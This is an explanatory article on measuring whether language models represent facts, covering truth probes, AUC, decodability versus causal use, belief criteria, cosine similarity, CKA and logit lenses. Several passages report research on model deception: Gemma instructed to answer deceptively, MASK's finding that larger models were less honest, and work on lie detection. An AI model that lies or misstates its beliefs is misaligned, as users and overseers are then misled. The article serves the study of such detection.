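# Measuring whether a neural network represents a particular fact

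## What it means for a network to represent a fact

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Much of its output depends on facts about the world. For example, almost any current model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. No programmer entered that fact. Training adjusted billions of numbers until the network predicted text well, and in the process those numbers came to carry information about France. Measuring whether a network represents a particular fact means looking for information about that fact in the network's internal computations or in its answers. Such measurements are fairly easy to make but harder to interpret, because "the network represents the fact" can mean several different things.

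### From a sentence to an activation

When a network receives the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", it splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through many layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps at each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network then updates the vector at each position separately. After a few layers, the vector for "is" therefore contains information from "capital" and "France".

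The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. The activation for the last token of the prompt matters most here because it draws on every earlier token and, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains, the network produces the next token from that activation alone. After the last layer, the network converts this activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. "Paris" should get most of the probability, "Lyon" a little, and "teaspoon" almost none. To write a longer text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the network again.

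*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025), a study of knowledge that models hold without expressing it, describes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Many sentences can express the same triple, so a measurement that changes with the wording reflects something about the sentence, not just the fact. For this triple, a wrong answer keeps the subject and relation but replaces Paris with another city.

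### Probes, thresholds and AUC

The usual instrument for reading activations is the probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines it as a second, separate classifier: researchers run text through the network, store the activations from one layer, and train the classifier to predict some property from them while the network itself stays fixed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum. If the activation is the list *h*₁, *h*₂, and so on, the score is

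score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that true statements tend to score above a threshold of zero and false ones below it. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and training produced weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. A statement with the activation (1.5, 0.5) would score 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so the probe would classify it as true.

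Here are invented scores for four statements, with a second column that adds 3 to each.

| Statement | True? | Score | Score + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris | yes | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | yes | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | no | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| The capital of France is Lyon | no | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Researchers often summarise a probe's quality by its accuracy, the share of statements it puts on the right side of the threshold. Another common summary is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe scores two true statements, about Paris and Canberra, and two false ones, about Lyon and Sydney. The Paris statement scores above both false ones, but the Canberra statement scores above only the Lyon one. The probe ranks three of the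 four true-false pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75, where 0.5 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The AUC calculation doesn't use a threshold. If we add 3 to every score, the AUC is still 0.75, but all four statements now score above zero. A researcher who took "above zero" to mean "believed" would then report that the network believes Lyon is the capital of France. A high AUC is evidence that the scores are in roughly the right order, but it doesn't justify saying that the network believes any particular statement.

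### Decoded, used, produced, believed

Someone who says that a network "knows" the capital of France may be making any of four claims. The fact is decodable if a probe can recover it from the network's activations. The network uses the fact if changing the representation changes the output. The network can produce the fact if it answers correctly when asked. The network believes the fact if it treats the fact as true in its other computations. Papers and headlines often conflate these claims, but evidence for one is weaker evidence for the others than it seems.

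A probe can decode a fact from a network that doesn't use it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this clearly in small networks that process strings of nested brackets. Probes recovered the depth of nesting, a distance, and the bracket currently on top of the stack. Deleting the depth and distance information had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the network's access to the top bracket severely damaged it.

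Truth probes on full-size language models show the same gap, though less cleanly. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the activations into thousands of separate features and listed them in two orders, first by how closely they lined up with the probe and then by how strongly they moved the logit margin, the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". Only 2 of the top 16 features on each list were the same. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. This probe therefore picked up some of what drives the answers, along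 with much that barely affects them. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, had already found in the language model BERT that how well a probe recovers a property did not correlate with how much the network relies on it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model uses a fact it represents. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found features for Texas active as an intermediate step. When they suppressed those features and switched on features for California, the model output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas, although a memorised shortcut ran in parallel. The researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts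 they tried.

Information can also affect a model's output in one task but not in another. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and the model put 76% of its probability on "BMW". "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. Yet when the researchers showed the model that answer and asked whether it was correct, the probability of "True" was 0.98. This is an imperfect example of a model using a fact without producing it, because the wrong answer "BMW Group" also got 0.98, "Volvo" alone appeared among the samples, and nobody intervened on the activations. A probe, however, ranked both correct answers above every wrong one. For about 7% of questions across three models, a probe ranked a correct answer above all the wrong ones even though no correct answer appeared in 1,000 samples.

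Saying something without believing it is more familiar, since actors do it routinely. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to answer in the character of historical figures such as Darwin. The model kept to the character in 98% of identity checks. On a truth probe's scale, where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the scores of falsehoods that the character would have endorsed rose by only 0.05. A truth probe measures only what can be decoded from the network, so this result alone doesn't show that the model disbelieved the falsehoods. A behavioural check supports that interpretation, since the model stood by them only 14% of the time when challenged.

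Decodability is not an easy first step that the other three claims build on. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports middle-layer activations that influenced the count even though probes could barely decode it from them. A failed probe therefore does not rule out that the network uses the information.

### What a belief representation has to satisfy

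Belief requires the most evidence to establish. One approach is behavioural. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when it is under no pressure to lie, provided that answer agrees with its answers to related questions. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also direct a traveller in the south of France to Paris when asked the way to the capital.

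Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to measure a language model's beliefs from its internals. Economists can infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept, but a language model cannot collect winnings, and its behaviour consists almost entirely of text. Its internals are completely open to inspection. The case against relying on behaviour is now somewhat weaker. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief from many of its responses, and for the best models a single stated probability recovers over 90% of the predictive power of that inferred belief. Asking a model for its probabilities works much better than it used to, at least for strong models, but it still cannot expose a model that misstates them, so internal measurements remain useful.

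Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether something measured inside a network represents a fact: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

To meet the accuracy requirement, a measurement must be correct on statements about which the network ought to have true beliefs. This restricts the test to settled matters, such as "Paris is in France". It excludes statements like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", because there is no agreed answer to check against. But on settled matters, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, and a probe may have learned to detect one of those instead. In earlier work, the same two philosophers took probes that scored over 80% on common facts and tested them with sentences containing "not" added. The probes' accuracy fell to between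 40% and 60%.

Measurements of a network's beliefs should be coherent. If a measurement shows that a network believes Paris is in France, it should also show that the network disbelieves that Paris is not in France. Rewording a sentence should not change the reading, and the reading for a compound such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should be consistent with the readings for its parts. A researcher can check coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows the exact number of stars in the Milky Way, but the degrees of belief that it is even and that it is odd should add up to one. Philosophers dispute how high a degree of belief must be to count as belief. Coherence alone is weak evidence that a probe measures what the network believes, because the probe could be tracking what most Westerners believe, which is also fairly coherent.

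Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe that reads beliefs about cities also reads beliefs about the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include this requirement for the researcher's benefit. A network might track truth in a different way for each topic, and it would then have beliefs of a sort, but no one could decode them in a new domain. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence that models fall short of uniformity, since the direction that separates true from false can differ between plain and negated statements about cities.

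The use standard requires the measurement to pick out something that the network draws on when it computes its output, in a role that suits a belief. Testing this again involves intervening on the network. For example, a model might recommend an umbrella to someone heading out into the rain. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, its advice should get worse. It is hard to know what to expect in general, because true beliefs help honest and deceptive models alike, but the two will output quite different things. Researchers tested these standards on language models in 2026.

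### Why false beliefs are the hard case

All of this is easier for true beliefs. Among the four invented scores, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" came out above zero and the Canberra statement below. The probe may have made a mistake, or the network may believe that Sydney is the capital, in which case the probe was right. The training labels count the Sydney score as an error either way, because they record what is true, while a measure of belief has to report what the network believes. A better-trained probe might push the Sydney score below zero and raise the AUC to 1, perhaps by finding some other cue to the truth in the activations. If the network does believe that Sydney is the capital, that probe would miss the false belief.

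A perfect truth detector could not reveal a network's false beliefs, because it would score every falsehood as false, including those the network believes.

Herrmann and Levinstein respond by postponing the question of false beliefs. They start with cases where the network's beliefs should match the world, much as someone learning an unknown language might start with remarks about the rain, and they hope to extend a proven method to errors later. Gekhman and colleagues do something similar by training their probe mostly on questions that the model already answers correctly, so that the labels describe both the world and what the model knows. This is sensible and removes one source of noise, but if truth and belief always agree in the training data, a probe cannot learn from it which of the two to track when they differ.

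### Why anyone wants the measurement

One use of reliably measuring a model's beliefs is finding its errors. A model may perform well overall and still be consistently wrong about some subjects, and these measurements would show which ones, including subjects nobody thought to ask about.

Measuring what a model believes also helps to tell a lie from a mistake. Ren and colleagues distinguish the truth, the model's belief and the model's statement. A model lies when it contradicts its belief in order to get someone to accept the statement, and it is inaccurate when its belief is false, so a model with a false belief could lie by stating something true. Honesty and accuracy vary separately. Among the models Ren and colleagues compared in 2025, those with more training compute were more accurate and, if anything, less honest. To label a lie, however, one has to know what the model believed when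 it made the statement, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows that a prompt can sometimes appear to change the belief. A model that contradicts in one conversation what it stated in another may have been honest both times.

How to check whether an edit or deletion worked depends on which of the four claims is at stake. Gekhman and colleagues point to earlier results suggesting that a fine-tuned model that can no longer recall a fact may still encode information about it. Someone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge therefore has to show that the fact is no longer decodable, and the model's failure to answer is poor evidence of that. Someone who wants to correct a fact has to show that the new version appears in answers to questions that were not part of the edit.

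## Comparing activations by similarity

To find out what changed inside a language model after editing a fact, a researcher can start by comparing its activations before and after the edit. Similarity measures take two activations, or two sets of activations, and return one number for how alike they are. They need no training and often no labels, so they take little effort to use, and researchers have used them to compare true answers with false ones and edited models with the originals. They are much better at detecting large changes than at showing whether a network represents one particular fact, because activations encode a lot about topic and wording alongside anything they encode about truth.

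### Cosine similarity

The most common measure for two activations is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. To compute it, we multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The length ‖*a*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *a*. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

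Suppose again that activations had only two numbers, the first for topic and the second for truth. "The capital of France is Paris" produces (10, 1) and "The capital of France is Lyon" produces (10, −1). The products add up to 100 − 1 = 99 and each vector has length √101, so the cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. A probe that used only the second entry would separate the two statements perfectly, because those entries have opposite signs, even though the cosine is close to its maximum of 1.

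The usual remedy is to subtract the mean. The mean of the two activations is (10, 0), which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine is −1. This result is uninformative because subtracting the mean of any two different vectors leaves exact opposites, so even two true paraphrases would have a cosine of −1. The mean has to come from a larger set of statements, but then subtracting it no longer fully removes the topic the two activations share. The table adds two statements about Australia, which brings the mean to (6, 0).

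| Statement | True? | Activation | Minus the mean | Cosine with average truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris | yes | (10, 1) | (4, 1) | 0.998 |
| The capital of France is Lyon | no | (10, −1) | (4, −1) | 0.965 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | yes | (2, 1) | (−4, 1) | 0.956 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | no | (2, −1) | (−4, −1) | 0.809 |

After centring, the Paris and Lyon statements have a cosine of 15/17, about 0.88, while the Paris and Canberra statements have a cosine of −0.88. Subtracting the mean removes only what all the statements share, so differences in topic remain.

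Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so cos(*a*, *b*) equals cos(*b*, *a*), and centring doesn't change this. Even if a network's activations for the "Paris" and "Lyon" statements were far apart, their cosine wouldn't show which statement the network represents as true.

### Similarity to known truths

Comparing a new statement with statements already known to be true avoids the symmetry. The researcher averages the activations of the known true statements to get a centroid, *c* = (*h*₁ + … + *h*ₙ)/*n*, and scores the new statement's activation *h* by cos(*h*, *c*).

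The last column of the table shows each statement's similarity to the centroid of the known truths, here the Paris and Canberra statements, which is (6, 1). The true statement scores higher than the false one within each country, but the measure fails across countries. The false Lyon statement scores 0.965, while the true Canberra statement scores 0.956 even though it helped to define the centroid. Any threshold low enough to classify the Canberra statement as true also classifies the Lyon statement as true. Subtracting the average false activation from the average true one would cancel the effect of the topic in this example, and some truth probes do this.

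Goloviznina and Kotelnikov (2024) used groups of answers in a similar way in an early study of real models, *I've got the "Answer"! Interpretation of LLMs Hidden States in Question Answering*. They took 200 questions from a Russian reading-comprehension dataset, each with five true and five false answers. They gave three models with 7 billion parameters the source text, the question and one answer at a time, and recorded the last token's activation at all 32 layers. Then they averaged the cosine similarity between each answer's activation and those of each group.

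| Comparison | LLaMA-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers with true answers | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| True answers with false answers | 0.734 | 0.767 | 0.701 |
| False answers with false answers | 0.779 | 0.808 | 0.752 |

In every model, an answer's activations were more similar to those of its own group (correct or incorrect) than to those of the other group, and the differences were statistically significant. Goloviznina and Kotelnikov concluded that correct and incorrect answers occupy two separate regions of activation space.

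That conclusion is too strong. The dataset had only about two true and two false answers per question, so GPT-4 Turbo wrote paraphrases to fill each group up to five. In one example, four of the five false answers are versions of "the servants reported that Anna died half an hour ago". These would have similar activations even if the model did not represent whether they were true. The averaging may also have inflated the results. As described in the paper, each answer's score is an average over all the answers in a group. If that includes the answer itself, which has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, removing it lowers the average similarity among false answers for LLaMA-2 from 0.779 to about 0.724, below the 0.734 between true and false answers. The same reversal happens in the other two models, and only the true answers would still form a cluster.

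Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, made a more careful comparison. They appended either the correct answer or a wrong option (a distractor) to each question, took the final-token activations *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ at every layer, and computed

adjusted similarity = cos(*h*⁺, *h*⁻) − average cosine of randomly paired completions

The second term corrects for the fact that activations from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other anyway. The test covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four multiple-choice benchmarks. Correct and wrong answers were generally further apart on the two benchmarks that mostly test knowledge (biomedicine and school science) than on the two that mostly test logic and mathematics.

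This might seem to show that models separate truth from falsehood more sharply when they only have to recall a fact. Wang and colleagues warn against that reading. Wrong answers to factual questions often name an entirely different thing, while wrong answers to reasoning questions are often near misses with similar wording. "Oxygen" and "nitrogen" differ in meaning in a way that "42 km" and "44 km" do not, and the activations would reflect this even in a model that didn't know the answers. Distance was also a poor guide to how easily a probe could find the correct option. In Qwen2.5 7B, a probe beat the baseline of always guessing the most common option by 22 percentage points on the biomedical benchmark and by 18 on the logic one, which is nearly the same. (The probe read the activations before the model had seen which answer was appended, so the comparison is rough.)

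### Comparing whole sets with CKA

Two networks can hold the same information in different coordinates, so comparing their activations entry by entry makes little sense. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing the pattern of similarities within each network. Their measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), works as follows:

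1. Run the same *n* statements through both networks, or through one network before and after a change, and store the activations as two tables, *X* and *Y*, with one row per statement.
2. Subtract the mean from each column.
3. Within each table, multiply every statement's activation by every other statement's, which gives an *n* × *n* grid of dot products.
4. Treat each grid as one long list of numbers and take the cosine similarity of the two lists.

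An algebraic identity gives the same result from smaller matrices:

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and stays the same if we rotate, reflect or uniformly rescale all the activations. This makes CKA useful for comparing networks trained from different random starting points. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match corresponding layers in such networks where earlier measures failed.

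For facts, the same property causes trouble. Take the four centred activations in the first table. The topic column has a sum of squares of 64 and the truth column a sum of squares of 4. Now change the network in one of three ways:

| Change to the network | CKA with the original |
|---|---|
| Swap the truth values of Paris and Lyon | 0.996 |
| Set the truth entry to zero for all four statements | 0.998 |
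| Reverse the truth value of all four statements | 1.000 |

Reversing every truth value is the most thorough change, but it gets a perfect score because it is a reflection, and reflections don't affect CKA. The other two changes barely affect the score because, as Kornblith and colleagues show, CKA weights each direction in proportion to the variance it explains in both networks. In this example, the topic direction contributes 64² = 4,096 and the truth direction 4² = 16, so topic counts 256 times as much.

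A larger set of statements dilutes one fact further. Suppose we had 10,000 statements, with topic entries of 4 or −4 and truth entries of 1 or −1 in equal numbers and all combinations. Swapping the truth values of Paris and Lyon lowers the sum of products in the truth column from 10,000 to 9,996 and leaves the topic column at 160,000. Then

CKA = (160,000² + 9,996²) / (160,000² + 10,000²) ≈ 0.999997

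The network now has the wrong capital for France, and CKA has fallen by about three parts in a million.

A single statement can change CKA a lot, but the size of the change depends on how far the statement's activation moves and has little to do with truth. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that if one activation moves far enough from the rest, CKA drops close to zero, however many others stay put. They confirmed this on an image classifier's activations for 10,000 pictures, though the activation had to move a long way. In the invented set of 10,000 statements, one activation would have to move about 530 units in a new direction to halve CKA, whereas changing the statement's truth value moves it by 2.

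### Does CKA detect changes that matter?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested CKA by damaging activations. They deleted principal components, the directions along which activations vary, from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the directions of least variation. They trained probes on what remained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable once the damaged activations had a lower CKA similarity to the originals than the activations of another BERT trained from a different random start.

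| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA detected the damage. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. PWCCA finds the directions along which two sets correlate best. PWCCA detected the damage earliest, but it also scored the same layer in two BERTs as more different than distant layers within one BERT, so it is too sensitive to random variation.

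CKA did better on coarser differences. Ding and colleagues also compared activations from different layers and checked whether larger measured distances went with larger differences in probe accuracy. On film reviews, the rank correlation was 0.91 for CKA and 0.89 for Procrustes. In the test with deleted components, it was 0.75 for CKA and 0.86 for Procrustes. All the measures were poor predictors of how well models trained from different random starts would handle unusual inputs, and none exceeded 0.13 on a test involving numbers. Procrustes looks like a better default than CKA, but it also allows reflections, so it would give a perfect score when comparing a network with a copy that had every truth value reversed.

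Davari and colleagues ran the opposite test and changed CKA while keeping the network's behaviour almost fixed. They retrained an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy to match its old outputs while producing CKA values they chose. They could make all its layers look alike or unlike while losing about half a percentage point of accuracy. They also made the grid of CKA values between layers form a picture of a Christmas tree, with accuracy still around 85%. They advise using several measures and asking what kind of similarity each one captures. They don't conclude that linear CKA is useless, and some of these manipulations may never arise in ordinary training.

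When activations have many more dimensions than there are examples, standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains. This matters for language models, whose activations have thousands of dimensions, if a researcher tests only a few hundred statements. A debiased version of CKA fixes this problem. However, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning, unlike those of measures based on how well one network's activations work inside another.

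Other improvements make it harder to detect a change in a single fact. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) tests measures on sets in which 98% of the points stay the same, and treats a score close to 1 as correct however far the other 2% move. The ordinal measures it proposes meet this standard, with guarantees that depend only on the proportion of outliers. This robustness is sensible for comparing whole networks, but it will hide a changed fact, which affects only a tiny minority of the points. Measures that respond more to individual items are also less stable across samples. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA was stable across 500 random draws of 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images.

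A pointwise measure avoids the averaging. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) scores each input separately, roughly by whether it keeps the same neighbours in both networks. Applied to facts, this measure could show that the Paris statement had moved, but not whether it had moved towards truth or falsehood.

### Tracking edits and deletions

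In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used CKA to study how editing and unlearning changed 13 language models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. Editing inserts a replacement fact, while unlearning aims to suppress the old one. The researchers varied the number of training samples and compared each altered model with its original.

| Training samples | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
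|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 0.958 | 0.852 | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Unlearning | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.692 |

Luo and colleagues took logarithms of the CKA values and rescaled each model's results to run from 0 to 1, so the 0.714 for an edit can be compared only with scores for other changes to the same model. It does not measure how similar the activations were in absolute terms. Editing produced a gradual drift, while unlearning produced a sudden drop between 10 and 100 samples. The rise at the end of the unlearning row suggests that the models moved back towards the originals between 100 and 10,000 samples, but two other measures of change, KL divergence and L2 distance, kept growing, so relying on one measure can mislead.

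Single-sample edits are the most relevant to individual facts. In Llama 3, these edits had CKA scores of 0.999 or 1 in all twelve combinations of four subjects and three levels of generality. In Gemma 7B, three of the twelve scored between 0.30 and 0.54. After those three edits, the model got about 23% of unrelated four-option questions right, which is no better than guessing, compared with 57% to 60% after the other nine. These accuracy results suggest that the low scores reflect broad damage to the model, which CKA is good at detecting, rather than a changed fact.

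CKA may also miss milder side effects. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an edit distorts activations most, relative to their normal size, in the directions where they vary least. Linear CKA gives those directions the least weight. The argument depends on simplifying assumptions, but if it is right, a high CKA after an edit is weak evidence that the edit did no harm elsewhere.

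Plain cosine similarity suits this job better, provided that the researcher chooses the statements with care. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) looks for side effects on knowledge close to an edited fact by slightly perturbing the fact's input vectors. The perturbed inputs needn't correspond to any sentence, so there is no correct answer to check. Instead, the method compares the final-token activations before and after the edit:

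stability = cos(*h*_before, *h*_after)

A low cosine similarity means that the edit disturbed the neighbourhood. Cosine similarity is enough here because the researcher only wants to know whether anything changed.

Similarity can also show where in the network an edit acts. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) finds that activations before and after its edits diverge more in the middle and late layers. To check that an edit had introduced the new fact, however, the paper instead used the rank of the new answer among all possible tokens.

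*STEAM* (2025) tests whether an edited fact fits in with what the model already represents by comparing it with a centroid. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to London, the researchers average the model's activations for other facts about London and measure how close the activation for the edited prompt comes to that average at each layer. After an ordinary edit, the activation changed but stayed apart from those for the other London facts. With the paper's own method, it moved towards them. A centroid suits this question because the question is about a topic, and topic dominates the measure. However, the result doesn't establish that the model now believes the Eiffel Tower is in London, since "The Eiffel Tower is not in London" might also come close to the London average.

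If "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital city is Paris" produce similar activations, this is some evidence that the network represents what the two sentences both say. The researcher should also measure how similar the activations for each are to those for "Lyon is the capital of France", which has almost the same words as the first sentence. If they are just as similar, the similarity reflects the subject matter or the wording and isn't evidence that the network represents this particular fact.

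## Ranking the true answer against its rivals

A rank measure tests whether a network favours the correct answer over wrong ones, which even a high similarity between two activations doesn't show. The researcher scores the correct answer and several wrong ones, using the network's output or its activations, and checks whether the correct one scores highest. For the capital of France, "Paris" has to score above "Lyon", regardless of how high either score is. Because every candidate completes the same sentence, the effects of topic and wording mostly cancel out. However, the result depends on which wrong answers the researcher includes.

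### Ranks in the output

The first widely used test of this kind was LAMA ("language model analysis"), from Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They turned facts from sources such as Wikidata, a public database, into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". They defined a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap correctly. Each model ranked the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the tested models had in common. The score, precision at *k*, is the fraction of facts for which the correct token is among the top *k*.

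Petroni and colleagues argued that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows, because the wording of the sentence affected the results and another wording might do better. But models also get answers right by guessing, so the score can overstate what they know. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, cites evidence that BERT could guess LAMA answers from superficial cues in the words, and that its accuracy dropped steeply when researchers added irrelevant statements or negations. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) points out that "Antarctica" was the right answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about which continent a place is on, so a model could do well on them without knowing anything about the places.

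LAMA also excludes any answer longer than one token, which is a severe restriction. The tokenizer of one popular model, RoBERTa, splits 88% of the names of 194 countries. Wiland and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking whole statements. They put each candidate into the same sentence and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens:

log P(statement) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + …

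The worked example gives these scores for the capital of Uganda, where a score closer to zero means a more probable statement.

| Statement | Log-probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala | −6.2 | 1 |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan | −7.1 | 2 |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu | −8.4 | 3 |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires | −9.8 | 4 |

Averaging over tokens worked less well than summing. The last tokens of a long name are easy to predict from the first ones, so averaging inflates the scores of long names.

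The BEAR dataset has 7,731 questions on 60 relations, mostly with up to 25 candidate answers each. Within a relation, every answer is correct equally often, and the dataset excludes subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as the Apple Watch for a question about its manufacturer. Random guessing would get 4.7% right. The 22 models scored between 11% and 67%, with Llama 2 13B the highest. Wording affected some models' accuracy. BERT's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80% when the template changed from "The capital of X is Y" to "Y has its governmental seat in X", while the Llama 2 models showed no drop.

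### Ranks inside the network

A researcher can also rank answers partway through the network. To compute its logits, the network rescales the final activation and takes its dot product with one stored vector per token, the token's output embedding. Vocabulary projection, often called the logit lens, applies the same step to the activation *h* from a middle layer:

logit of a token = rescaled *h* · output embedding of that token

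This amounts to skipping all the remaining layers. The researcher sorts the vocabulary by these logits and finds the rank of the correct token. If "Paris" ranks 9,000th at layer 5 and first at layer 20, the answer became readable somewhere between those layers.

Two common summaries of these ranks are Hits@1 and mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Hits@1 is the share of facts for which the correct answer ranks first. MRR is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank. If the correct capitals of France, Australia and Uganda rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, Hits@1 is 1/3 and MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10)/3, or about 0.53. MRR gives partial credit when the correct answer ranks below first, but a drop from first to second lowers it far more than a drop from tenth to eleventh.

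Vocabulary projection assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which isn't always true. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the method often failed on BLOOM, a family of multilingual models. In more than half of the layers, the top-ranked token was often the last token of the input. The projection also favours some tokens regardless of the prompt. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, this bias was 4 or 5 bits in most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large model from another family differed by 0.0068 bits. A bias towards "Lyon" and against "Paris" could reverse their ranks, although a shift that affected all tokens equally would not change them.

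The tuned lens corrects for this. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues train a matrix *A* and a vector *b* so that projecting *Ah* + *b* instead of *h* gives a result as close as possible to the model's final output. Because the training target is the model's output and not the correct answer, training does not reward the lens for adding facts that the model lacks. For the same reason, the lens seems less suited to finding facts that a model represents but fails to output.

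### Reading the answer from the subject

Both lenses are usually applied where the network is about to predict the next token. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the activation for the subject's name. On an older account, the weights store facts as a lookup table with an entry for each fact, so the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a geometric alternative, in which the vector for "France" could be a sum of codes for "Paris", "French" and "euro", and a small network could pick out the one that matches the relation. They proved that for *N* subjects and *R* relations, vectors of about 6*R* log₂ *N* numbers are enough, so doubling the number of subjects adds only about 6*R* numbers to each vector.

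Small networks trained on random facts learned something like this. The researchers froze a trained network and rewrote only the subject vectors to encode a new set of random facts. The network answered many questions about the new facts correctly without retraining, so it had learned a general way of selecting facts and hadn't just memorised the old ones.

Many of these networks' errors were near misses, which Hits@1 counts as plain failures. With 4,096 subjects, 16 relations and vectors of only 48 numbers, accuracy was 59%. In 84% of the errors, the network gave a different attribute of the right subject, much like answering "French" when asked for the capital of France. The median rank of the correct answer on these errors was 3 out of 4,096. A candidate set of only cities would hide this kind of error, because "French" would not be in it.

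For real language models, the researchers trained a linear map for each relation to turn the subject's activation into a vector with a high cosine similarity to the output embedding of the answer's first token. They then applied each map to subjects left out of the training and ranked the whole vocabulary by closeness to the resulting vector. Across five models, the average MRR at the best layer was 0.69 for facts about people, between 0.55 and 0.58 for companies, buildings and programming languages, and 0.44 for films. They repeated the test on T-REx, a set of facts matched to Wikipedia text, using only facts that the models already answered correctly or nearly so. The correct token ranked first for 53% to 55% of these, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer.

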